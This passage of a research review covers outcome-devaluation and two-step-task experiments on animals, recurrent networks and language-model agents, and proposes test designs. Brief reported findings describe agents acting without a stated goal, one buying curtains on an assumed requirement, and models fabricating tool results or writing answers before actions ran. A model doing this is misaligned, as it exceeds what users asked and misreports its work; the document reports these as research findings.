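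The agent's expectations about episode length can still affect its choice. A network that has always had 100 choices per episode may not expect this one to end after a single choice, so it may start by trying actions to gather information. For example, it might choose A to check whether red tokens are really worthless.

### Extinction as learning about a new situation

Extinction does not erase what an animal learned from reward. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011) trained rats to press a lever for food in one chamber. The rats stopped pressing during extinction in a second chamber, but pressed again when they returned to the first. This return of the old behaviour is called renewal.

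An earlier experiment found that renewal also occurred in a third chamber, where the rats had never pressed. The increase was small, but 15 of 16 rats pressed more there than in the extinction chamber. Other rats earned food and went through extinction in the same chamber, and they also pressed more when they moved to a new one. Learning which chamber provided food would not explain renewal in a new chamber, so extinction seems to teach a rat something new that applies mainly where the rat learned it. Todd and colleagues also found that longer training strengthened renewal.

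A context can be smaller than a whole chamber. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, had seven pigeons choose between two pictures on a touchscreen. For extinction, they moved each bird to another arm of the arena and changed the screen's background colour. They then restored either the original arm or the original colour. When the colour had been on the screen while the birds made their choices, restoring it produced the strongest renewal, even though it was a much smaller feature than the arm. Peschken and colleagues conclude that animals learn which features serve as a context.

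The pigeons also quickly stopped choosing the previously rewarded picture. The criterion for extinction was avoiding that picture on at least 17 of the last 20 trials, and the birds met it after about 26 trials on average. A typical bird could therefore have chosen the picture without reward at most about nine times. Each session had a training phase followed by extinction, so the birds had plenty of practice at detecting the change.

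Latent-cause theories explain these results by supposing that an animal sorts its experiences into hidden situations and learns separately about each. When reward stops abruptly, the animal may infer that it is in a new situation and leave its knowledge of the old one unchanged. If the animal was rewarded only occasionally during training, a run of unrewarded trials is less surprising, so the animal has more difficulty telling extinction from training. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* therefore predicts that occasional reward during training will reduce the later return of the extinguished behaviour.

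A fast artificial learner might also treat an extinction test as a new situation. It could then stop showing its preference for B after one missing token and show it again when the training display returned. Unlike an animal, an agent with frozen weights loses this knowledge completely if the experimenter resets its memory and it has saved no notes.

### When devaluation seems to belong to another situation

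A planning agent can also fail a devaluation test before any reward goes missing. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated rats that used only model-based choice but sorted their experience into hidden situations and learned separately where actions led in each. At each choice, the rats estimated their current situation from features such as the surroundings and whether a lever was present, and used that estimate to plan.

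On each of 30 training trials, a simulated rat could press a lever for a pellet and then eat it for a reward of 1. During devaluation, the rat had no lever but started 15 trials with a pellet, and eating it led to illness, worth −3. Control rats ate pellets safely and became ill on separate trials. Garrett and colleagues then gave each rat one lever trial without food and one trial on which it could eat a pellet. They ran 20 simulations of four rats for each condition.

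The simulated rats that had become ill from the pellets pressed less than the control rats when devaluation took place in the training chamber, but about as much when it took place elsewhere (*p* = .87). In the second case, the rats had assigned the illness to a different situation from the lever, so they still planned to get a good pellet on the lever trial. Missing rewards cannot explain this, because the rats chose before any pellet could fail to arrive. In an experiment with real rats, Bouton and colleagues had found the same effect of changing the place.

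Longer training had a similar effect even when everything happened in one chamber. After 60 training trials instead of 30, the devaluation no longer reduced pressing significantly. After so many good pellets, the rats found the illness more surprising and were more likely to attribute it to a new situation. This reproduces the effect of extended training that Adams found in 1982, but without any habits.

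The simulated rats also avoided the pellets in the consumption test, whether or not they had stopped pressing. This test had no lever and began with a pellet, so it resembled the devaluation phase more than the lever test did. The consumption test, which is the usual check that devaluation has worked, therefore cannot rule out this explanation.

In the token task, an agent might learn in a separate phase that red tokens are worthless but assume this holds only in that phase. When A and B reappeared, it would infer that the original situation had returned, expect red tokens to have value again, and choose A as often as B. An experimenter would classify this choice as habitual, even though it depended on the outcome the agent expected. Telling a language model that red tokens are now worthless everywhere might prevent this. If their reward were silently set to zero in a separate phase, the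 agent would have to work out whether the change applied elsewhere.

Garrett and colleagues showed that a planner can behave this way, but they did not show that planning explains why real rats persist. They think animals probably use simpler methods as well. They also say their account fits less well when experimenters devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill, because the animal is still full during the test, which should discourage pressing. The account also doesn't easily explain why animals sometimes keep pressing when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. An animal that inferred a new situation would begin without expecting the lever to bring food, so it should press less.

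Even so, the setting of a test can affect what animals choose after they have eaten their fill. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* tested the same rats in the training context, a context associated with ordinary chow and one associated with junk food. In the first two contexts, the rats pressed less for the food they had just eaten than for the other food. In the junk-food context, they pressed about equally for both. Their total pressing did not differ between contexts, so a general loss of interest in pressing does not explain why the preference disappeared.

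## What published tests of artificial agents can show

Most published tests of flexible choice in artificial agents keep delivering outcomes while the experimenter measures behaviour, so they are rewarded tests, and agents can relearn during them. Relearning can explain the whole result when the experimenter measures how often an agent still performs an action after hundreds of trials. But a test that measures how one outcome changes the next choice can be informative even though outcomes keep arriving.

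### The two-step task

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and others introduced in 2011, examines single choices. On each trial the agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two rooms, where the agent may receive a reward. Suppose action A usually leads to a red room and action B to a blue room. In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2018, each action led to its usual room 80% of the time and otherwise to the other. One room gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. These rates had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial, so the agent had to keep track of which room was better.

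The most informative trials are those in which an action leads to the room it reaches less often. Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in the blue room and gets a reward. A simple model-free agent raises its stored value for A and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based agent treats the reward as evidence that the blue room is better, and becomes more likely to choose B, which usually leads there. If the model-based agent initially considered both rooms equally likely to be the better one, this one reward raises the probability that the blue room is better to 90%. B would then earn a reward about 69% of the time, and A about 31%.

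| What happened after the last action | Simple model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeats the action | Repeats the action |
| Less usual room, reward | Repeats the action | Switches |
| Usual room, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Less usual room, no reward | Switches | Repeats the action |

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, measure how model-based an agent's choices are by comparing two averages. Written as a score, the comparison is

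½ [*S*(usual, reward) + *S*(less usual, no reward)] − ½ [*S*(less usual, reward) + *S*(usual, no reward)]

where *S* is the share of trials on which the agent repeats its last action. A perfectly consistent model-based agent would score 1. A simple model-free agent should score about 0 however fast it learns, because it responds to a reward in the same way whichever room the reward came from. Fast relearning alone therefore cannot produce a high score, although it can produce a low total of choices of A in a rewarded devaluation test.

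Trials that lead to the less usual room also partly resemble devaluation, because a model-based agent that finds a reward in the blue room then values B more highly even though it has not just performed B. But no outcome is devalued in the two-step task. Both rooms give the same kind of reward, so the task cannot show whether an agent knows which kind of outcome each action brings.

### The recurrent networks' choices

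Wang and colleagues first gave the task to a recurrent meta-learner in 2016. In that version, each action led to its usual room 75% of the time, and the better room stayed the same throughout an episode. With its weights frozen, the network repeated and switched actions in the model-based pattern. As with the slot machines, its performance fell to chance without the reward input.

In 2018, researchers trained networks on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 more episodes. As in an earlier test, the networks' choices were purely model-based, without the mixture of model-based and model-free choices that people often show.

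But Akam and colleagues had shown in simulations that an agent can produce this pattern with a fixed response to the last result, such as choosing B after any reward in the blue room.

The 2018 paper partly answers this objection by examining how the result of each of the previous five trials affected the next choice, which can expose an agent that responds only to the last result. The paper says that, in data from 21 rats, the pattern over several trials rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. It also reports a corresponding analysis of the network's choices.

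This analysis is good evidence against a fixed response to the last result, but not against the other strategy that Akam and colleagues simulated, in which an agent estimates which room is currently better and has learned one response for each case. The network could have learned this strategy, because A's usual room and B's usual room stayed the same throughout a million training trials.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based planner and a standard model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the part of the model-free learner's errors that differed from the planner's accounted for almost none. This shows that the network's reward predictions took the structure of the task into account. However, the planner also kept an estimate of which room was better. An agent with the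 same estimate and two learned responses would probably make very similar predictions, so the match does not show that the network worked out where A and B led each time it chose.

The results still support the conclusion that the network used each reward in a way that fitted the links between actions and rooms. It may have represented those links and consulted them, or training may have built them into its responses. Changing the links would help to distinguish these possibilities. If action A started leading mostly to the blue room, a planner that knew about the change would reverse its choices at once, but an agent with two learned responses would need to learn new ones.

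### A version with changing transitions

Moskovitz and colleagues changed the task for this reason. In their version, there was a 5% chance on each trial that A and B would exchange their usual rooms. A separate input showed which arrangement was in force, but the agent had to learn what the input meant. An agent that knew which room was better could no longer choose well if it ignored this input.

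The agent had two recurrent networks. A control network chose the actions, and a default network learned to imitate it. Training pushed the default network to stay simple and penalised the control network for departing from the default network's choices. With suitable settings, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default network the model-free one. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent's behaviour became less model-based.

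This clean division came from a search over 54 combinations of settings, most of which produced a mixture of the two patterns. The simulation therefore shows that a pressure towards simplicity can produce this division, but not that it usually does.

The changing transitions also make a fixed rule harder to learn, but an agent could still learn one. It would need four responses instead of two, one for each combination of better room and arrangement, and the control network had 16,000 episodes of 100 trials to learn them. A stronger test would use an arrangement that the agent had never met in training, such as one with a third room, and let the agent see where the actions led before any reward was available.

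### Rewards remembered from much earlier

Most two-step experiments examine the influence of recent trials. In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave a network a long-term memory that stored its internal state with a cue and restored that state when a similar cue appeared. In their version of the task, a cue from an earlier trial sometimes reappeared. If the agent then reached the same room as on that trial, it always received the same reward.

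To benefit from a cue, the agent had to recall which room it had reached and what it had received there, then choose the action that usually led to that room. The network with the added memory received more reward than a network without it. Ritter and colleagues modelled its choices as a mixture of four strategies: model-free and model-based responses to the last trial, and the same two responses to the remembered trial. On trials with a cue, the network seemed to combine both responses to the last trial with a model-based response to the remembered one.

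The agent received rewards throughout, and the fit compares only the four listed strategies, so it cannot rule out a learned rule that resembles one of them. The experiment does show that a single old outcome can influence a choice many trials later. An experimenter who wants to prevent relearning therefore has to control what an agent can retrieve as well as what it has just seen.

### Behaviour after 750 trials

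Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated two experiments on habit, in which the timing of the measurement matters much more. For 100 to 2,000 trials, their agent chose between pressing a lever, which earned 1 point half of the time, and "leisure", which always earned 0.1 points. The researchers then changed the rewards, trained the agent for another 750 trials, and only then measured how likely it was to press the lever.

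| Phase | Average reward for pressing | Average reward for leisure |
|---|---|---|
| First training phase | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Contingency degradation" | 0 | 0.1 |

In the omission version, the agent could earn the larger reward only by not pressing. In both versions, agents with longer initial training pressed more at the end. The paper attributes this to the default network, which gradually learned to press, and to the penalty for departing from it, which then made it harder for the control network to stop pressing. Consistent with this explanation, removing the default network weakened the effect.

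These results measure relearning, because by the time of the measurement the agent had had 750 trials in which to learn what its actions now earned, and the training algorithm was still adjusting its weights. In a simple model-free learner with *η* at 0.1, the value of pressing would fall from 0.5 to below 0.1, the value of leisure in the degradation version, after only 16 unrewarded presses. After 750 trials such a learner would have almost stopped pressing, although it never represented what pressing produced. An agent that still presses at that point is slow to adjust, but it might be slow for many reasons.

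Measuring the first choice after the change would not have helped either, because the agent could learn about the new rewards only by pressing or not pressing.

The degradation version also differs from the procedure it is named after. In contingency degradation, as Balleine describes it, the outcome still occurs but no longer depends on the action. In the simulation, pressing stopped earning anything while leisure earned the same small reward as before, which is closer to extinction with an alternative available. The simulated agent had an easier problem because every press went unrewarded, whereas an animal in a true degradation experiment might press, receive food and have to work out that the food would have come anyway.

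The simulations support the paper's own claim about speed, that the longer this agent trained on pressing, the more slowly it gave up pressing. They are an interesting model of why practice makes behaviour harder to change, but they give no evidence about whether the agent pressed for the sake of the reward.

Another simulation in the same paper comes closer to testing a first choice. A cue indicated one of two goals in a grid, and the agent learned to walk to that goal. One goal was active in 90% of the 30,000 training episodes and the other in 10%. When the cue indicated the rarer goal, the complete agent went there from any starting point. Without the control network, the agent went to the more common goal instead.

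Relearning can't explain this difference, because the cue indicated where to go before the agent took a step. But the agent had practised reaching the rarer goal in about 3,000 episodes, so it could have learned a separate set of movements for each cue. The result shows that the control network made behaviour depend on the current goal, but not whether the agent would avoid a goal that lost its value after training.

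### Changing a value away from the action

Some experiments let subjects learn about a change in one phase and test their choices in a later one. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues gave people a task with three phases. In the first, they learned that two starting points led through different sequences of places to a large and a small reward. In the second, they started partway along each sequence and discovered that something had changed. In the third, they judged or chose between the original starting points, which they had not visited since the change.

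The token task could follow the same plan. An agent would learn that A leads to a red room with a valuable token and B to a blue room with a less valuable one. The experimenter would then place the agent directly in each room, where it would find that the values had been swapped. Finally, the agent would choose once between A and B. A simple model-free agent would still prefer A. To prefer B, an agent would have to combine what it learned in the rooms with its knowledge of how to reach them.

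Momennejad and colleagues either changed the rewards at the ends of the sequences or left the rewards in place and changed the routes to them. A planner should cope with both changes, but an agent that relies on the stored predictions of a successor representation should cope only with the change in rewards.

People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that they relied partly on stored predictions. They must also have used some other method, because they did not fail completely when the routes changed. The two-step pattern alone would be a poor way to find this out, because the standard version of the task keeps the routes the same.

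The exit experiments of van Seijen and colleagues and the revised test of Wan and colleagues apply the same principle to artificial agents. The agents get new experience only near the changed exit. If an agent then starts elsewhere and makes a good first choice, that is evidence that it has applied the new information to places it has not revisited.

These tests were mainly designed for agents that learn by adjusting their weights. A recurrent meta-learner might pass them without knowing which room A leads to. If many of its training episodes had contained the same three phases, it might have learned to reverse its preference in the third phase after a surprise in the second. That rule would fail if the test sometimes changed both rewards and sometimes changed neither.

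### Language models on the two-step task

Researchers have mostly given language models the two-step task as text. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave it to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and found signs of model-based choice. The prompt included the results of earlier rounds, so GPT-3, like the recurrent networks, received outcomes throughout the task. The same conclusion therefore applies, that the model's choices reflected how rewards and transitions fit together. GPT-3's training data may also have included descriptions of the task, which was already well known in psychology, and some of its answers may have followed the published pattern.

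The later results with Centaur answer a different question, which is how well a model can predict people's choices, including those in the two-step task. Centaur's developers made it by further training an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on written records of 160 psychological experiments containing more than ten million human decisions. The record of a person's session includes their earlier choices and outcomes, so if they tend to switch after a reward in the less usual room, a good predictor will learn to predict a switch.

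Accurate prediction therefore does not show that Centaur would choose in a model-based way to earn rewards for itself. An agent can predict well but adjust poorly when rewards change. In the experiment described earlier, Centaur was slow to leave an option that no longer gave more reward.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They argue that researchers commit an "ascription fallacy" when they take a match between a model's answers and people's answers as evidence that the same mental process produced both. To support this, they gave five other language models written information about the structure of the two-step task and asked them to predict people's choices. None of the five had Centaur's special training, yet they predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically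 significant.

The comparison also has weaknesses. It used 300 human decisions from 150 trials. Da Pelo and colleagues could not always obtain the probabilities that the models assigned to each choice, so they asked for every prediction 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They did this at the least random setting, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer. A model that assigned a choice a 60% probability might therefore give it almost every time. The counts therefore only roughly indicate the models' confidence, which the measure of fit is supposed to capture.

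Even so, the main point of the criticism does not depend on an exact tie. If a model can predict people's choices from a description of the task, predicting well is weak evidence about how that model, or Centaur, makes its own choices.

### Language agents given a different task

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full outcome devaluation experiment on a language model, with two equally trained actions, a separate devaluation phase and a test without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber have proposed one for AI agents. The experiment in which an agent picked up a key after the door was gone is similar, but it had no second action for comparison.

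Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They changed an agent's task and measured its next action in simulations of household chores, science experiments and an online shop. The agent read a description of its task, a record of what it had done so far and a description of the current situation. It saw no outcome between the change of task and the measured action, so relearning could not affect the result.

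The first experiment replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left everything else the same. The models could either act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the most capable models in the study, acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shop. It was much more likely to act when the record suggested an obvious next step. In the household setting, it acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a step, compared with 28.9% when an important choice remained open.

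Some models acted even after noting that the task was missing or unclear. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 920 of its 960 actions. In another example, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page selling curtains. It wrote that nobody had stated the goal, assumed that grey must have been a requirement because it had selected it, and bought the curtains.

Some of this behaviour may not be habit. An agent holding a phone beside a safe might reasonably guess that someone wanted the phone in the safe. It would then be acting for an outcome it had inferred from its own record. The experiment shows that these models often act without a stated goal when they could have asked for one, but it cannot show whether they would ignore a goal they had.

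In a second, more direct test of this, Liu and colleagues replaced the original task with a complete new one for which the next recorded action was wrong. For example, the record might lead up to choosing a blue product when the new task was to choose a red one. They checked that the new task could be completed from the same situation, then measured how often the model still took the old action.

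The researchers repeated this measurement while training seven smaller models to imitate recorded sequences of actions. In most settings, the models took the old action more often as training went on. They also generally gave less attention to the words of the task description and more to the current situation. (Attention is a measurable quantity inside the network that sets how much each word contributes to the next step of processing.) One model, which the researchers had trained to restate its task before acting, correctly wrote that it should put two phones in the safe, but then it put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

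This is a good measure of first choices, and the increase looks like habit because the situation seems to trigger the action whatever the agent is now supposed to achieve. However, there are two other possible explanations. The first is that training made the models better at producing the recorded actions in general. A model that rarely chose the blue product under the original task would also rarely choose it under the new one. To separate this general improvement from insensitivity to the task, an experimenter should compare how often the model takes the action under each of the two tasks, as a devaluation experiment compares A with B.

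The second possibility is that the models were continuing the pattern in the transcript, where the record of earlier steps still belonged to the old task. Language models tend to repeat or extend what they read. This record was the same at every stage of training, so it cannot explain the increase by itself, but training may have strengthened the tendency to continue it. Such an agent might respond properly to a new task in a fresh conversation.

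A change to the training method gives some evidence against the explanation that the old action persists only because the model has become more competent. Liu and colleagues compared how likely a model was to produce each recorded response under its original task and under a similar task. They added a penalty whenever this difference became smaller than it had been at the start of training. With the penalty, one model, Qwen3-8B, took the old action less often after a change of task, and its average success on kinds of task it had not trained on rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. If greater competence were the only cause of persistence, one would not expect a method that reduces persistence to improve success as well.

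The experiment still differs from outcome devaluation because the new task told the model directly what to achieve, and often named the object or colour it should choose. A model could pass by matching the words of the task to the available actions. In the token task, the agent has to remember for itself that action A earns the worthless tokens.

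## How to test a fast learner without teaching it

After devaluation, the results of earlier test choices can influence every choice a fast learner makes except the first. Each animal makes only one first choice, which is very little data. An experimenter can save an AI agent's exact state just before the test, make many copies and give each copy a single choice. No copy finds out what, if anything, its action earned.

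### Testing a recurrent network

For a recurrent meta-learner, the token task could run as follows:

1. Freeze the weights and start an episode. Offer A and B one at a time, so that the network practises both equally.
2. Save the network's state and continue from it in three branches. Red tokens lose their value in one branch, blue tokens lose theirs in another, and nothing changes in the third.
3. Carry out the devaluation with both actions unavailable, by showing the network tokens of each colour with their current rewards.
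4. Save the state of each branch.
5. Restore a copy, offer A and B together, and record the probability that the network gives to each.
6. Discard the copy before it receives any result, then repeat the procedure with new episodes.

The saved state has to include the network's current inputs as well as its hidden state. The networks of Wang and colleagues also received their last action and last reward as inputs and, in the slot-machine tasks, the number of the current step. If these inputs are wrong when the experimenter restores a copy, the copy is in a situation that the original never reached. The last event before the test could also affect the choice. A few blank steps after the devaluation would prevent one branch from starting the test just after a reward of 0 and another just after a reward of 1. Training needs to include blank steps and free tokens, or the network may respond to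 them unpredictably.

The branches provide a simple score:

sensitivity = *P*(A when blue is worthless) − *P*(A when red is worthless)

With the choice rule used earlier, a goal-directed agent would score about 0.99 and a habitual agent 0. An agent that always prefers A, or always picks the option on the left, would also score 0, because its preference is the same in both branches. The branch without devaluation shows how strong that preference is.

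The experimenter can read *P*(A) directly from the network's output, so one copy is enough if the network and the display are fixed. Counting the choices of 1,000 copies would estimate a true probability of 50% only to within about three percentage points. More copies are useful for varying the display, such as by swapping the positions of A and B.

### Copies, episodes and training runs

Testing copies of one saved state shows how one network behaves after one history. An experimenter has to run new episodes to see how it behaves after other histories, and Wang and colleagues used 300 in their slot-machine tests. To find out what a training method usually produces, the experimenter has to train more networks from scratch.

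Suppose someone trains ten networks and tests 1,000 copies of each. Six networks avoid A after devaluation and four do not. The experiment has 10,000 choices but only ten training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that would produce a goal-directed network is therefore 31% to 83%, and testing more copies of the same networks would not narrow it.

Liu and colleagues took account of this problem when they measured how often language models kept taking an old action after the task changed. They kept all the responses from one task together when calculating uncertainty, and noted that their intervals covered the choice of test cases but not differences between training runs. To compare training methods, they trained each model three times with each method. In the household setting, one method's success rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points across the three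 runs, which was larger than any difference between the methods' averages.

The experimenter should also choose which networks to report before seeing their devaluation results. Reporting only the networks that passed would show that such networks can exist, but not how common they are. Wang and colleagues selected their five best training configurations using half of the test episodes and reported performance on the other half.

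### Testing a language-model agent

A language model's saved state is all the text it reads before acting, together with anything else it can open, such as memory files. Each probe uses a new branch, a copy of the conversation that starts at the saved point and ends after one choice. The steps are:

1. Let the model practise A and B, either within the conversation or through further training of its weights.
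2. Devalue red tokens without letting the model perform A.
3. Save the conversation, the memory files and any other files the model can change.
4. Open a new branch, offer both actions, and stop the model as soon as it chooses one.
5. Record the choice without carrying it out or returning a result, then delete the branch and restore the files.
6. Repeat this with the names, order and colours of the actions balanced.

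Liu and colleagues showed in their experiments that most of this is practical. They returned models to saved points in recorded tasks and collected five or ten responses at each. They scored only the model's final action, not actions it only considered in its reasoning. When they measured persistence, they kept unreadable responses in the total. Schulz and Scheuber recommend reporting how often the model refuses or goes off task in each condition, because a change in refusals could be mistaken for a change in preference.

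Balancing the order matters because some models are biased towards particular positions in a list. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers to multiple-choice questions between four positions. This changed the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, by up to 56.9 percentage points when the prompt included five example questions. GPT-5.2's score changed by only 2.2 points in the same setting, but by 20.8 points on questions in Chinese when it reasoned briefly before answering. Models that reasoned at length were almost unaffected.

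*Bits or permutations?* (2026) mentions an earlier suggestion that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top choices. A habitual agent would be in this position, because A and B seem equally good to it. If it tends to pick the first option and the experimenter always lists B first, it will look goal-directed. Two option orders, two pairings of actions with colours, and two choices of which colour to devalue make eight versions of the test, and each should have the same number of branches.

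For language models, counting complete answers is usually safer than reading the probability of the first word. *Bits or permutations?* cites evidence that the two can disagree, and that when they do, the complete answers depend less on the order of the options. A model that reasons before choosing may also not settle on an action until the end of its answer. Leaving the model's usual randomness on lets the counts reflect how strong its preference is. With 100 branches, the count would estimate a true probability of 50% to within about ten percentage points.

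### How outcomes can leak in

Withholding the tokens is not enough if the agent can learn about them in some other way. The main channels are:

- Messages about the action. A tool might return an error after A and a confirmation after B. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, a grey circle still followed each response in the extinction test, as it had followed unrewarded presses of the correct key in training. It appeared for both actions, so it could not show which one was better.
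- Running totals. A score or budget that changes after B but not after A reveals the rewards even if the tokens are hidden.
- Early termination. If an episode ends once the agent has earned enough, its length carries information about reward. An agent that keeps notes could use this in later episodes.
- Memory and shared files. One branch might save a note that another branch reads. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) points out that the software around an agent supplies earlier tool results, stored skills and system instructions with every call, so even a new conversation may contain old information.
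- The agent's own writing. A model may write down the result it expects and then continue as if it had happened.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives an example of the last problem. It examined 469 runs in which proprietary models gave a wrong answer without having used a tool. In all but seven, the model wrote both an action and its final answer in a single response, so it stated a result before the action could run. The software did not stop the model after it wrote an action. Adding a rule to do so would prevent this in a devaluation test.

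Returning an empty result would be a poor substitute for ending the branch. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that models sometimes reported a value even when they had used a tool correctly and received an unusable reply. They did this less often when the instructions gave them an acceptable alternative to answering, and one such sentence cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. If a test has to continue after a result is hidden, the instructions should explain what the gap means and let the model say that it does not know the result.

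Reasoning before the first choice is not itself a leak, because a goal-directed model may use it to work out that A brings worthless tokens. But the experimenter should check the reasoning for results that never occurred, and report the choices both with and without the branches that contain them.

Automatic checks can catch some other leaks. Liu and colleagues used scripts to remove every copy of the original task, including copies inside earlier observations, and to confirm that none remained. They also excluded shopping records that contained search queries, because a query might repeat what the customer had asked for. In a devaluation experiment, a script could search each branch for rewards and totals that the agent should not be able to see.

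### The experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose

Compulsive behaviour, in which someone repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences, might come from weak goal-directed control or from habits that long repetition has made too strong. Schulz and Scheuber designed their devaluation experiment to compare these two explanations. Either could lead an agent to keep choosing A after red tokens lose their value.

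In the proposed experiment, a language-model agent learns by earning rewards for its responses to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by stating that the outcome is now worthless or, without announcing the change, by running a separate phase in which the outcome earns no reward. Both copies then take a test without feedback.

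A statement leaves less for the agent to work out than the silent method does, but the agent may still misunderstand it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, people received a message that acquiring one of two outcomes, gold or diamonds, would now reduce their money. People whose ratings of the two outcomes differed more afterwards tended to change their behaviour more, although the correlation was modest (0.32). The paper concludes that some apparent habits came from misunderstanding the instructions.

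Language models are also trained on texts about habits and may behave as those texts describe. One check is to have models from other developers predict the results in advance. If they predict a result correctly, it could reflect either a real effect of training or extrapolation from published text.

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a "told copy", which is the same agent without the training but with a written account of the training history in its context. In the token task, this copy would read that A had earned red tokens many times and B blue ones, then go through the same devaluation and test. If both copies kept choosing A, the experiment could not show that training had done more than a description would. If only the trained copy did, and another task had shown that the told copy can use such descriptions, we could conclude that training had added something. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber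 consider this difference weaker evidence than a result that the other models failed to predict.

The two explanations of compulsion differ in three predictions. If goal-directed control is weak, the agent should be about equally insensitive to devaluation after brief and long training, and should know little about which response earns which outcome. Switching off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses should not restore sensitivity. If habits are too strong, the agent should become insensitive only after long training and should still know which response earns which outcome, and switching off that part should restore sensitivity.

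Schulz and Scheuber give the most weight to switching off the pathway, because the agent receives the same text before and after, and extrapolation from that text therefore cannot explain a change. But this test needs a network with separable goal-directed and habitual parts, which they say current designs rarely provide.

Nobody has run this experiment. Schulz and Scheuber derived the predictions from published theories and tried the forecasting method on an earlier study of anxiety in GPT-4. They also reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had measured a forecast or used a told copy.

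The proposal rules out feedback, but a fast learner could still infer from a series of unrewarded choices that rewards had stopped. Giving each copy only one choice would prevent this. Several independent runs at each training length would show whether any difference came from the amount of training or from chance variation between runs.

### Comparing the available designs

An experimenter may want more than one choice from each agent or be unable to copy the agent. The alternatives all allow more choices but depend on further assumptions.

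| Design | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | Neither outcomes nor missing outcomes can affect the choice | Each copy gives only one choice, and later behaviour remains unknown |
| Hidden outcomes | The agent can make many choices while believing that outcomes continue | The agent has to understand and believe the explanation |
| Training with the reward input sometimes absent | A network can learn that hidden rewards still count | The experimenter has to train a new agent, which may learn differently |
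| Short extinction test, analysed choice by choice | It works without copying and resembles the animal tests | Missing outcomes can affect every choice after the first |

*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* tested people without showing them the results of their presses. In each of 36 trials, participants saw two outcomes, one that had earlier required a left press and one that had required a right press. A red cross marked the outcome that no longer earned money, and participants had to press the button for the other. The experimenters told them that correct presses still earned points and that they would see their total at the end.

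*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* shows how a test can repeat the same question many times without giving feedback. A language model could receive similar instructions, and the experimenter could ask it in separate branches what it believes about the hidden results. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* hid food videos behind black patches and asked people to guess which video was playing. Guessing probably encouraged them to keep treating the deliveries as real.

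A recurrent network cannot read instructions, so it has to learn from experience that hidden rewards still count. Parisi and colleagues describe an agent that can give up some reward to switch on a monitor showing its rewards. Once it knows where the reward is, it does best by leaving the monitor off and collecting the reward without seeing it. In the token task, the experimenter could hide the tokens and rewards during some parts of training and signal this with a separate input. The hidden rewards would still count towards the total that training increases. These parts should not coincide with changes in what A and B earn, or the network may learn to treat the signal as a warning of change.

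This training may also make the network learn less well if it hides rewards too often. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that removing the previous reward from an agent's inputs made it adapt less well in simulated movement tasks. This happened even when most rewards were zero, because the pattern of zeros carried information about the task.

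Hiding rewards does not prevent every kind of learning either. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that adapt without rewards when the effects of their actions change. Such an agent could learn from what it sees after choosing A, so the experimenter has to control those observations too.

In a short extinction test, the experimenter should report each choice separately, along with what the agent had already tried. If the agent can be copied, the experimenter can also measure the effect of a missing token directly by running two copies from the same saved state. One copy performs B and receives nothing, while the other waits for the same number of steps. The difference between their probabilities of choosing B next shows how much the missing token weakened the preference for B.

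If the experimenter can copy the agent, the agent's first choice should be the main result, because it needs the fewest assumptions about what the agent believes. The other designs are useful for studying how the preference lasts or changes.

### Adding a rewarded test

A rewarded test can then show how the agent responds to the devalued outcome. Animals have to take this test after the extinction test, but an agent's saved state can be copied, so the two tests can run on separate copies without influencing each other. The copies in the rewarded test make perhaps 20 choices and receive the tokens they earn.

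The first choices in the two tests should agree, apart from random variation, because the copies start from the same state and have not yet received any results. A larger difference would mean that their starting states differed, or that something in the display revealed which test was coming.

| First choice | Later choices in the rewarded test | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids A | Avoids A | The agent already knew that A brought worthless tokens |
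| Does not avoid A | Avoids A | The agent relearned, or the red token reminded it of the devaluation |
| Does not avoid A | Does not avoid A | The agent has a habit and learns slowly, the devaluation failed, or the agent is copying its earlier choices |
| Avoids A | Chooses A as often as B | The agent has lost track of the devaluation, or still finds red tokens worth having |

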